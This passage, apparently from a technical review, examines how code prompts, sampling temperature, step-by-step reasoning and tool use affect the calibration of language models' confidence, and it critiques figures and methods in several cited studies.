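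The advantage of running code doesn't hold on Date Understanding. Li and colleagues encouraged the model to call functions that don't exist in Python, such as one that looks up the date of a holiday, and counted any program that failed to run as wrong. When the model supplied the results of the lines that Python couldn't run, accuracy rose from 59% to 75%. Failed programs can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, as well as lowering agreement.

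Giving a model a calculator when it reasons in prose helps show how much of code's advantage comes from correct arithmetic. According to Gao and colleagues, earlier researchers found that a calculator raised Codex's accuracy with prose on GSM8K by 2.3 percentage points, while switching to code raised it by 6.4. Correct arithmetic therefore explains only part of the gain on GSM8K, where most of the numbers are small. A calculator would probably help more on GSM8K Hard, where the numbers are larger.

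The way a program is written also affects accuracy, even when Python runs it. On GSM8K, replacing meaningful variable names with single letters lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for prose. Adding comments that explained the letters raised it to 69.0%. Writing each solution as a one-line expression gave 47.8%.

These tests all measure accuracy, but an equivalent test of calibration would be straightforward. Researchers could take existing prose samples, recalculate every sum in Python, carry the corrected numbers through to the final answer, and measure ECE again. If the corrected prose had the same ECE as code, the interpreter would explain the original difference. If code still had lower ECE at the same accuracy, its format would be the more likely reason.

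### Changing the sampling temperature

If less varied samples improve calibration, a lower sampling temperature should too. A model converts each token's score into a probability, and dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1.0, the first has a probability of 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and more than 0.999 at 0.1.

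Kabra and colleagues repeated their comparison with both Llama 2 models at four lower temperatures. The table gives the average ECE over the five benchmarks. The figures for the 13B model at temperature 0.1 leave out GSM8K Hard because its published column is a copy of another.

| Temperature | 70B, prose | 70B, code | 13B, prose | 13B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.086 | 0.100 |
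| 0.7 | 0.123 | 0.068 | 0.116 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.067 | 0.142 | 0.131 |
| 0.3 | 0.155 | 0.124 | 0.211 | 0.201 |
| 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.208 | 0.380 | 0.278 |

For the 70B model, ECE was usually lowest at 0.5 or 0.7 and rose sharply at 0.1. The main exceptions were prose on Date Understanding and GSM8K Hard, where 1.0 was best. For the 13B model, 1.0 was best in six of the ten combinations of benchmark and format.

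Below temperature 1.0, code had lower ECE than prose in 18 of 20 comparisons for the 70B model and 15 of 20 for the 13B model, including one from the copied column. These comparisons aren't independent, and accuracy seems to matter a great deal. With the 70B model, code was more accurate than prose in the 18 comparisons where it had lower ECE, and less accurate in the other two.

Those two were on GSM8K, where the full results show why lowering the temperature helps at first and then hurts:

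| Temperature | Entropy, prose | Entropy, code | Accuracy, prose | Accuracy, code | ECE, prose | ECE, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 59.3% | 63.9% | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 66.0% | 67.9% | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 66.9% | 67.2% | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 64.9% | 63.4% | 0.057 | 0.097 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 0.219 | 0.257 |

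As the temperature falls, the answers agree more, while accuracy rises slightly and then drops back. At a temperature of 1.0, the model is underconfident in prose, with average confidence of at most about 0.48. At 0.1, its average confidence is at least 0.67, well above its accuracy of 58.6%. ECE is lowest between these temperatures, where confidence is close to accuracy. At a temperature near 0, all ten samples would be the same, so ECE would be 1 minus accuracy.

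Code had lower entropy than prose at every temperature, meaning its outputs agreed more. This extra agreement was associated with lower ECE when the model was underconfident and higher ECE when it was overconfident, but the ECE differences at temperatures 0.3 and 0.1 are only about 0.04 and could be chance. On this benchmark, switching to code had much the same effect as lowering the temperature slightly.

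The 13B model is less accurate, so its confidence overtakes its accuracy at a higher temperature. The same is true of the 70B model with prose on GSM8K Hard, where accuracy never exceeded 28% and ECE reached 0.418 at temperature 0.1. With code on Object Counting, accuracy stayed above 90% at every temperature, so ECE was only 0.07 at temperature 0.1.

Kabra and colleagues call changing the sampling temperature "temperature scaling" and compare it to Platt scaling, but standard temperature scaling and Platt scaling adjust confidence after a model has answered. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling for classifiers by dividing the classifier's scores by one number, chosen using a separate set of labeled examples. This doesn't change the classifier's answers or their accuracy. Changing the sampling temperature produces new reasoning and new answers, and Kabra and colleagues didn't use separate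 examples to choose the best setting.

When each format uses its best temperature on each benchmark, code has the lower ECE in all ten pairs, averaging 0.058 versus 0.082 for prose. This comparison is fairer than using one temperature for both, but it understates each format's ECE because it picks the lowest of five noisy results. A better test would choose the temperatures on one set of questions and measure ECE on another.

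### Agreement between prose and code

Combining formats can expose mistakes that repeated samples in one format miss. Yue and colleagues used this to save money. Their system sampled many answers from gpt-3.5-turbo and accepted the most common one if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it sent the question to GPT-4, which was much more expensive. The samples came from one prompt, two prompts with different solved examples, or a mixture of prose and code.

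The table compares settings on GSM8K and on Navigate, a BIG-Bench Hard task about whether a series of directions leads back to the start. Cost is relative to using GPT-4 for everything.

| Source of gpt-3.5-turbo's samples | GSM8K accuracy | Cost | Navigate accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prose prompt | 92.9% | 37% | 90.1% | 24% |
| Two prose prompts | 93.7% | 35% | 94.8% | 38% |
| Prose and code | 94.8% | 38% | 96.6% | 40% |
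| None (GPT-4 only) | 95.8% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |

On Navigate, the system using one prose prompt required all the samples to agree and was still about 7 points less accurate than GPT-4, so the cheaper model must often have given the same wrong answer in every sample. Mixing formats worked best on most of the six benchmarks, but on Date Understanding, using two code prompts did slightly better at the same cost.

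When the model made a mistake in prose, a second prose prompt often led to the same mistake, while a code prompt more often led to the right answer or a different wrong one. In one problem, Blake runs 3,000 yards and Kelly runs 2,920, so the difference is 80. The model left out Kelly's first 200 yards under both prose prompts and answered 280. The program used the wrong distance for Kelly's later runs and printed 6,520. Ten prose samples that all gave 280 would produce a confidence of 1.0. Five of those samples and five programs that all printed 6,520 would produce a confidence of 0.5. The lower confidence would be a useful warning, even though both answers are wrong.

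Mixing formats doesn't necessarily reduce ECE, because it also lowers agreement on questions the model gets right. Yue and colleagues found that agreement fell for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones. When they plotted accuracy against agreement on GSM8K, they saw no significant difference in calibration between their voting methods. The benefit was mainly in separating right answers from wrong ones, which ECE doesn't measure.

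Prose and code samples can still agree on a wrong answer. When more than 60% of gpt-3.5-turbo's mixed samples agreed, the answer was right 96.4% of the time on GSM8K but only 88.7% of the time on Date Understanding. Requiring more than 80% agreement raised the Date Understanding figure only to 90.0%. On CREPE, a set of questions about cause and effect in written procedures, Llama 2 13B's answers with more than 60% agreement were right only 63.9% of the time.

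## Does reasoning step by step help or harm calibration?

Step-by-step reasoning can help or harm calibration, depending on the model and how confidence is measured. In base models, it worsens the calibration of sample agreement on mathematics. In the instruction-tuned vision-language models that researchers have compared, it improves the calibration of sample agreement but usually worsens that of answer-token probability. Stated confidence tends to be better calibrated when a model considers alternatives and corrects itself, but longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve it further.

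### Base models become underconfident

Nakkiran and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, including Qwen and Llama, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

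Each prompt included five solved examples in one of three styles. The concise examples gave a word, phrase or number, the sentence examples gave a full sentence, and the CoT examples showed step-by-step reasoning. Only the mathematics prompts used CoT examples. Confidence was measured as the agreement among 50 samples per question.

| Model | Prompt | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Concise or sentence | Good in nearly every test, on all four sets |
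| Base | CoT | Underconfident on both mathematics sets |
| Instruction-tuned | Concise or sentence | Often poor, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | CoT | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once, so mathematics isn't the problem. Without CoT, base models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as much larger ones.

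The underconfidence comes from majority voting. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at every question, and its other attempts scatter among many wrong answers. With 50 samples, the right answer is almost always the most common one, so accuracy is close to 100% while confidence is about 0.6, and ECE is about 0.4. If the researchers instead graded one random sample per question, accuracy would be 60% and a confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated.

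Voting over sampled answers helps much less when a model lacks the knowledge to answer. If a base model gives "Lyon" in 60% of its direct answers to a question, drawing more samples only confirms that Lyon is its most common answer. Across many questions where the most common answer appears in 60% of samples, that answer is right about 60% of the time.

Some of CoT's harm to calibration may depend on the sampling temperature. Kabra and colleagues found that a lower temperature reduced Llama 2 70B's underconfidence on GSM8K.

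A base model that answers mathematics questions directly may be well calibrated, but it usually makes many more errors than it does with CoT, so good calibration doesn't make direct answers the better choice.

### Why would predicting text produce calibrated answers?

Base models are not trained to be calibrated about their answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues propose that calibration is a side effect of training to predict the next token.

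**Miscalibration makes predictions worse.** During training, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Suppose that on a group of questions, the model's top answer has a total probability of 0.7 across all its phrasings but is right only 60% of the time. Scaling those phrasings down to a total of 0.6, and everything else up to 0.4, would reduce the average loss by:

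0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023

A similar adjustment is available whenever confidence and accuracy differ. If no adjustment of this kind can reduce the loss, the model is calibrated.

Training should already have removed any error that the model could easily learn to correct, because correcting it would have lowered the model's loss.

**The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict its own answer.** A language model can't rescale whole answers directly, because it writes one token at a time. It has to start shifting probability with the first token. For each possible next token, let g be the probability that the response will end in the top answer if the model writes that token. The model has to multiply the token's probability by:

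1 − g + kg

It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The factor k depends on the size of the adjustment and is about 0.64 in the example above. A token's probability is multiplied by 0.64 if the token guarantees the top answer, by 1 if it rules that answer out, and by a number in between otherwise.

The model must therefore be able to predict g before it finishes its response. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, where the model can predict how likely it is to answer Paris before it generates the wording. In a long word problem, it would have to predict at the first line of reasoning how likely it is to answer 8, and a model that could do this would have little need for the reasoning.

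This explains why base models might be calibrated with direct answers but not with CoT. It doesn't predict whether they will be overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated with CoT.

The argument also doesn't cover training with a different objective, such as rewarding preferred responses. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example responses, and a version trained first by imitation and then on preferences between responses. The third was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, since imitation uses the same loss as ordinary text prediction, but the result comes from only one family of models.

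### Proof, conjecture and a test

Nakkiran and colleagues prove two parts of the argument. The first is that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its confidence can reduce its loss, whichever rule is used to decide whether two answers are the same. The second is that a small addition to the model can make the adjustment if the values of g are available.

The rest of the argument is conjecture. Earlier theoretical work supports the idea that training leaves no easy improvements, but it proves only a weaker result. Even if a small addition to a model could represent an adjustment, the model may not learn it easily. The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on, for example, questions about common misconceptions, where much of that text may be wrong.

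They tested the overall claim with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, under all three prompts on GSM8K. For each of the 15 combinations, they trained an adapter to give the original model's final answer immediately, which meant skipping the reasoning under the CoT prompt.

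The adapters learned from 50 of the original model's own answers to each question, so the training used no answer key. On 2,000 other questions, the team measured how far each adapter's predictions were from the original model's distribution of answers:

gap = adapter's average loss − entropy of the original model's answers

The gap is 0 if the adapter predicts the distribution perfectly. Combinations with a small gap also had low calibration error. Those with CoT, plus the smallest model with the sentence prompt, had large gaps and high calibration error.

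This supports the theory, but not strongly. Nearly all the hard-to-predict cases used CoT, so anything else about CoT that harms calibration would produce the same pattern. The smallest model's result with the sentence prompt is more informative because it involves no reasoning, but it is a single case. A stronger test would use only CoT and compare problems whose final answers are easy to predict with those whose final answers are hard to predict.

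### Reasoning inflates answer-token probability

Welch and colleagues studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested four instruction-tuned models with and without a CoT prompt: Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B, and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The four sets of questions covered pet breeds, general knowledge, visual mathematics and university-level problems. This gave 16 comparisons for each source of confidence:

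| Source of confidence | Average ECE without CoT | Average ECE with CoT | Comparisons where CoT lowered ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 3 of 16 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it is confident | 0.34 | 0.33 | 10 of 16 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.34 | 0.24 | 16 of 16 |

The effect on answer-token probability was sometimes large. For InternVL3 on visual mathematics, ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.20, although accuracy barely changed.

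Welch and colleagues call the cause implicit answer conditioning. By the time the model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually settled on that answer, so the answer's tokens are easy to predict. Their probability reflects that the answer follows from the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong. In one example, the model measures something as 3 inches when the correct length is 2. Its confidence in 3 rises as the reasoning approaches that conclusion, and ends up higher than it was without reasoning.

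To test this explanation, the researchers took 3,900 responses from the smaller Qwen model in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer. They replaced each mention with a mask and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. The measure was the prediction rejection ratio, where higher means a better ranking:

| Text before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.50 |
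| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.48 |
| Reasoning with the same number of random tokens masked | 0.21 |

Masking the answer restored nearly all the lost ranking ability, while masking random tokens restored little. This is good evidence that stating the answer early causes much of the harm. But on visual mathematics, masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed numbers that the calculation needed. The experiment measured ranking, not ECE.

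The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the inflation. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, probably because models write more about harder questions.

Sample agreement avoids the problem because it compares different lines of reasoning. The probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning a model might write:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

Suppose a model's reasoning about the earlier bagel problem ends at 8 dollars in seven of ten samples and at 38 dollars in the other three. In each sample, the final number follows from the reasoning before it, so its token probability is close to 1. Agreement on 8 is only 0.7 because it also accounts for how often the model's reasoning leads to a different answer.

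### Why does agreement improve in one study and worsen in the other?

Chain-of-thought reasoning made sample agreement worse calibrated in Nakkiran and colleagues' base models but better calibrated in Welch and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, probably because the models' calibration differed to begin with. Instruction-tuned models that answer directly tend to give the same answer in every sample. When they reason first, their samples can follow different lines of reasoning, which lowers agreement.

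Gemma 3 4B's results on the university-level problems are a clear example of this. With CoT, its accuracy rose only from 18.6% to 20.3%, while its ECE fell from 0.752 to 0.542. If the model was overconfident at every level of agreement, its average confidence fell from about 0.94 to about 0.75, so nearly all the improvement in ECE came from lower confidence.

Higher accuracy probably contributed in other cases, but it can't explain all of them. In five of the 16 comparisons, the ECE of agreement fell even though CoT lowered accuracy. Some of these improvements were tiny, including a drop from 0.310 to 0.304 for the larger Qwen model on general knowledge.

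A base model is not overconfident when it answers directly, so it becomes underconfident if CoT spreads out its samples while voting raises its accuracy. Instruction-tuned models can end up either overconfident or underconfident, as they did on the two mathematics sets.

This explanation combines two separate studies, and Welch and colleagues tested no base models. Their sampling settings also cut off unlikely tokens, which tends to raise agreement. Testing base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models with the same questions and settings would show whether the starting point explains the difference.

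### Stated confidence improves when the reasoning includes doubts

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models, which have learned to write long chains of thought that explore alternatives and correct mistakes. Both kinds had to reason step by step before choosing one of ten confidence ranges, so the study compares two kinds of CoT rather than CoT with direct answers.

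Six reasoning models answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC than its non-reasoning counterpart. But the published tables list the same 16 figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, so someone probably copied one row by mistake. Without those two models, the reasoning model did better in 21 of 24 comparisons.

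The two factual sets allow the fairest comparison because reasoning hardly improves accuracy on them. The table gives results for three pairs, with the ordinary model first:

| Models | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 51.7%, 49.1% | 0.297, 0.195 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 81.4%, 82.4% | 0.084, 0.029 | 64.0%, 57.0% | 0.246, 0.209 |
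| EXAONE 3.5, EXAONE Deep | 71.5%, 68.7% | 0.130, 0.104 | 51.1%, 45.2% | 0.302, 0.288 |

The reasoning models had lower ECE in every case, even when they were less accurate. The EXAONE differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the Qwen differences are not.

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the team used GPT-4.1 to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought. They then gave the edited reasoning back to the model and asked for its answer and confidence:

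| Reasoning | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the passage about its confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and corrections | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point in the first four rows, so it can't explain the changes. Removing the alternatives and corrections left the model about as badly calibrated as it was without any reasoning. Removing the hedges raised ECE but also raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.78 to 0.84. The model's stated confidence was then almost always either 95% or 65%, which was too high on average but still separated right answers from wrong ones.

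A prompt can produce some of the same benefit. Yoon and colleagues gave ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to imitate. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA, while its accuracy rose by less than 3 points. The other two models' ECE fell by 0.05 or less. The style of reasoning in a prompt's examples can therefore affect calibration even when every prompt asks for prose.

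Ordinary CoT doesn't seem to have this benefit. The team interrupted models at different points in their reasoning and found that the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they went on. The ordinary models had their best Brier scores on NonambigQA before writing any reasoning.

### Does thinking for longer help?

Reasoning for longer does not necessarily make a model reason more critically. When Yoon and colleagues extended the reasoning of reasoning models by adding "Wait," to the end, calibration did not reliably improve.

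Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The effect on stated confidence depended on whether the extra reasoning improved the answers. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more than accuracy did. Extra reasoning can't recover a fact the model doesn't know, but it can make the model more confident.

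According to the paper's abstract, reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but its results also show better calibration on average. The clearest evidence of harm comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On those, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. ECE equals average confidence when every answer is wrong, so these increases show that the models became more confident in persistent mistakes. That matters for safety, but calibration also depends on how much their confidence in correct answers rose.

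Mei and colleagues also told four reasoning models to think step by step. This made little difference to accuracy or calibration, presumably because the models already reason that way. Comparing direct-answer and CoT prompts is therefore of little use for a reasoning model unless researchers can turn its reasoning off.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) measured how well a model judges experts' confidence, not how well it judges its own answers, so it is weaker evidence against long reasoning than it seems. The study asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how confident the United Nations climate panel's experts were in statements from the panel's reports, from low to very high. With no reasoning, the model overestimated the experts' confidence by 6%. With a reasoning budget of 384 tokens, it overestimated by 21.3%.

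That error concerns the experts' judgment and doesn't show how sure the model was of its own answers. A model could guess that the experts had "high" confidence while thinking its guess was probably wrong. The test also used only 300 climate statements. Accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The initial gain could easily be chance.

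*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) reports figures that can't be right. For Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, it lists an ECE of 0.035, although average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.155. By the paper's own formulas, ECE can't be lower than that difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, also without reasoning, it lists an ECE of 0.044 and a difference of 0.49.

If the differences are correct, they contradict the paper's claim that more reasoning causes overconfidence. The smaller model's overconfidence fell from 0.49 with no reasoning to 0.245 with the most. But the study used only 47 trick questions, and only 42% of the responses had a readable answer and confidence, so it is weak evidence for or against the claim.

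### Confidence before and after solving

A model can also state its confidence before it starts reasoning. *CALIBER* explains that this number should mean something different from confidence stated afterward. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, its confidence before an attempt should be 0.6. After an attempt, its confidence should be higher if the answer is right and lower if it is wrong. Both numbers can be calibrated, but the later one can be more informative.

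*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent models in any of these comparisons. The models first estimated their chance of solving each problem without attempting it. They then solved it step by step and estimated the probability that their answer was right.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
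| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Solving the problem first made little difference to ECE on trivia, where a model mostly either knows the answer or doesn't. It improved both models' calibration on mathematics. On logic puzzles, it greatly improved GPT-5.4's calibration but worsened Claude's by 0.13, more than the margins of error can easily explain. Claude's AUROC on these puzzles also fell, so its confidence became less useful for finding its mistakes. Kale found that both models' confidence stayed high after they gave made-up answers, which suggests that a model's own solution can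 make it confident even when the solution is wrong.

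## Does running code improve calibration in models that use tools?

Running code seems to improve calibration mainly when it makes a model more accurate. The direct evidence comes from one small model, which remained severely overconfident on hard problems.

Under a code prompt, the model writes one program and never receives the program's output. A model that uses tools can call the interpreter several times, reading the output or error message and revising its work before it gives a final answer. If a program crashes because of a misspelled variable name, the model can correct the name and try again, whereas under a code prompt that sample would be lost.

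Most studies of tool use ask the model to state its confidence, but the comparison of single programs with prose measured confidence by how often samples agreed, so their ECEs aren't directly comparable.

### A small model with an interpreter

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, without tools, with a prompt explaining how to use a tool, and after it had also learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

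The tool was a Python interpreter for competition mathematics (MATH-500 and two years of AIME) and a search engine for factual questions (NQ and HotpotQA). The table gives accuracy and the model's average stated confidence in its wrong answers:

| Questions | Accuracy: no tools | Prompted | Trained | Confidence when wrong: no tools | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
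| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| NQ (search) | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |

The model became less confident in its wrong answers when it used the interpreter and more confident in them when it used search. Xuan and colleagues measured confidence only on questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, to make the comparison fair. On MATH-500, that leaves at most 115 questions.

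Prompting alone made the model much worse at mathematics, probably because a model this small isn't good at using an interpreter without practice.

### Why confidence in wrong answers is not ECE

Mean confidence on wrong answers leaves out the right answers and doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong. A model could get a better score by lowering its confidence in every answer, even if it was already well calibrated.

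We can estimate ECE from the table by treating the confidence in wrong answers as the model's average confidence and subtracting accuracy. This should be slightly too low, because models are usually a little more confident when they are right. The last column gives the ECE that Xuan and colleagues report for the trained model, and the estimates are within about 0.03 of it:

| Questions | Estimate, no tools | Estimate, prompted | Estimate, trained | Reported, trained |
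|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.151 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.692 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.687 |
| NQ (search) | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.528 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.699 |

A model's confidence in its wrong answers and its ECE sometimes move in opposite directions. Prompting the model to use code lowered its confidence in wrong answers but probably raised its ECE, because its accuracy fell by more than its confidence. Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers on NQ, but its ECE probably fell by about 0.2 because it got far more questions right. The paper's conclusion that search harms calibration and code helps therefore depends partly on which measure is used.

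Search quality also matters. On SimpleQA-verified, another set of factual questions, the trained search model got 34.8% right when it searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, and its ECE was 0.610. With a live web search, it got 76.2% right. At that accuracy, even a model certain of every answer would have an ECE of only 0.24.

The model trained to use code became better calibrated on all three mathematics sets. On MATH-500, higher accuracy explains about three quarters of the improvement. If the model had kept its original confidence of about 0.97, the rise in accuracy to 77% would have lowered its ECE from 0.34 to about 0.20. Its reported ECE is 0.151. On the AIME problems, higher accuracy explains less than half of the improvement, and lower confidence explains the rest.

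A fall in confidence from 0.97 to 0.89 still leaves the model badly overconfident. A perfectly calibrated model's average confidence in its wrong answers can't be higher than its accuracy. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 77.0%, so its average confidence in wrong answers should be no higher than 0.77. On AIME 2024, that average should be no higher than 0.18, but it was 0.868.

### Adding a reward for calibration

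Xuan and colleagues then trained the model with a reward that also depended on its stated confidence q:

- right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the reward. A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong answer at most 0. The team designed this gap to avoid a problem with a simpler reward based on the Brier score, which gives right and wrong answers the same reward when the model has zero confidence. With that simpler reward, the 3-billion-parameter search model had an ECE of only 0.091 on NQ, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

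If the chance of being right is p, the confidence that earns the highest expected reward is:

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

This equals p only if the two constants are equal. A larger β₂ encourages the model to understate its confidence.

The new reward lowered the code-using model's ECE on every set of problems:

| Problems | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.151 | 0.057 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.692 | 0.573 |
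| AIME 2025 | 0.687 | 0.519 |

The result on MATH-500 is good, but an ECE above 0.5 on AIME means the model's confidence was still nearly useless as a probability. The training also did little to help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.622 to 0.636 on MATH-500 and from 0.489 to 0.548 on AIME 2024.

### Visible and invisible errors

Xuan and colleagues think the interpreter helps because some errors in code are visible. A syntax error or a crash shows the model that something is wrong, while a search engine returns results whether or not they answer the question. But code with a logical error can run without any warning. If they are right, an interpreter should lower a model's confidence in some wrong answers and leave it high in others, which fits the modest drop in the pilot study.

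*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) offers some support. It compares a model's stated confidence with an estimate based on how the model did on earlier tasks. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and can fail without any visible error, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.72 across four models, compared with 0.86 for the experience-based estimate. The estimate's advantage was largest where failures were not visible. However, AUROC measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures, not calibration.

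Feedback also helps only if the model uses it. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models that had learned to use an interpreter for mathematics. The researchers used a language model to check more than 32,000 solutions for conflicts between the solver's reasoning and the interpreter's output. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict, and in more than half of those conflicts the solver followed its own reasoning instead of the output.

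Sometimes the model answered incorrectly even though the interpreter's output was right. In one problem, the model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The program printed the correct answer, 17, but the model gave 18, which it had reached through its own reasoning. Ignoring a correct output accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of model and problem set. These percentages are approximate because they depend on the reviewing model's judgment.

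Xu and colleagues found that models gave higher probabilities to the tokens in a program when another model scored the reasoning before it as sound. They used this to add an instruction after each program's output, which was to believe the result if the program's average token probability was at least 0.96 and to reconsider it otherwise. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points in eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The study didn't measure ECE, but it suggests that models have some information about when to trust their code and don't use it well.

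Seeing more feedback can also lower a model's confidence whether or not the task will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed models an agent's partial work on a programming task and asked whether the agent, which was built on the same model, would succeed. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the actual success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop gave almost no information about which tasks would succeed.

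### Can a model tell whether its code is correct?

If logical errors are hard to see, models should also struggle to judge code that nobody has run. An early study, *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024), found that they did. It tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now old, on writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. In most of the experiments, code counted as correct if it passed tests that the model hadn't seen.

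GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.17 on a set of simple programming problems, where it was right 72% of the time, and 0.60 on a set of real bugs, where it was right 19% of the time. Token probabilities were often no better. When GPT-3.5 completed a line of code with an average token probability above 90%, the result passed its tests only 52% of the time. A high token probability means the code is a likely continuation of the text, which can be true of buggy code too.

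Recalibration reduced the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but many of the adjusted confidences were nearly constant, so they were no more useful than the overall success rate. The adjustments also didn't always transfer between tasks. One that Spiess and colleagues fitted to line completion gave an ECE of 0.54 on function writing, compared with 0.08 for an adjustment fitted to function writing itself.

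Newer code models are also overconfident. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one example, a program should compare every pair of items in a list but compares only neighboring ones. It runs normally but gives wrong results, and its average token probability is about the same as that of a correct program.

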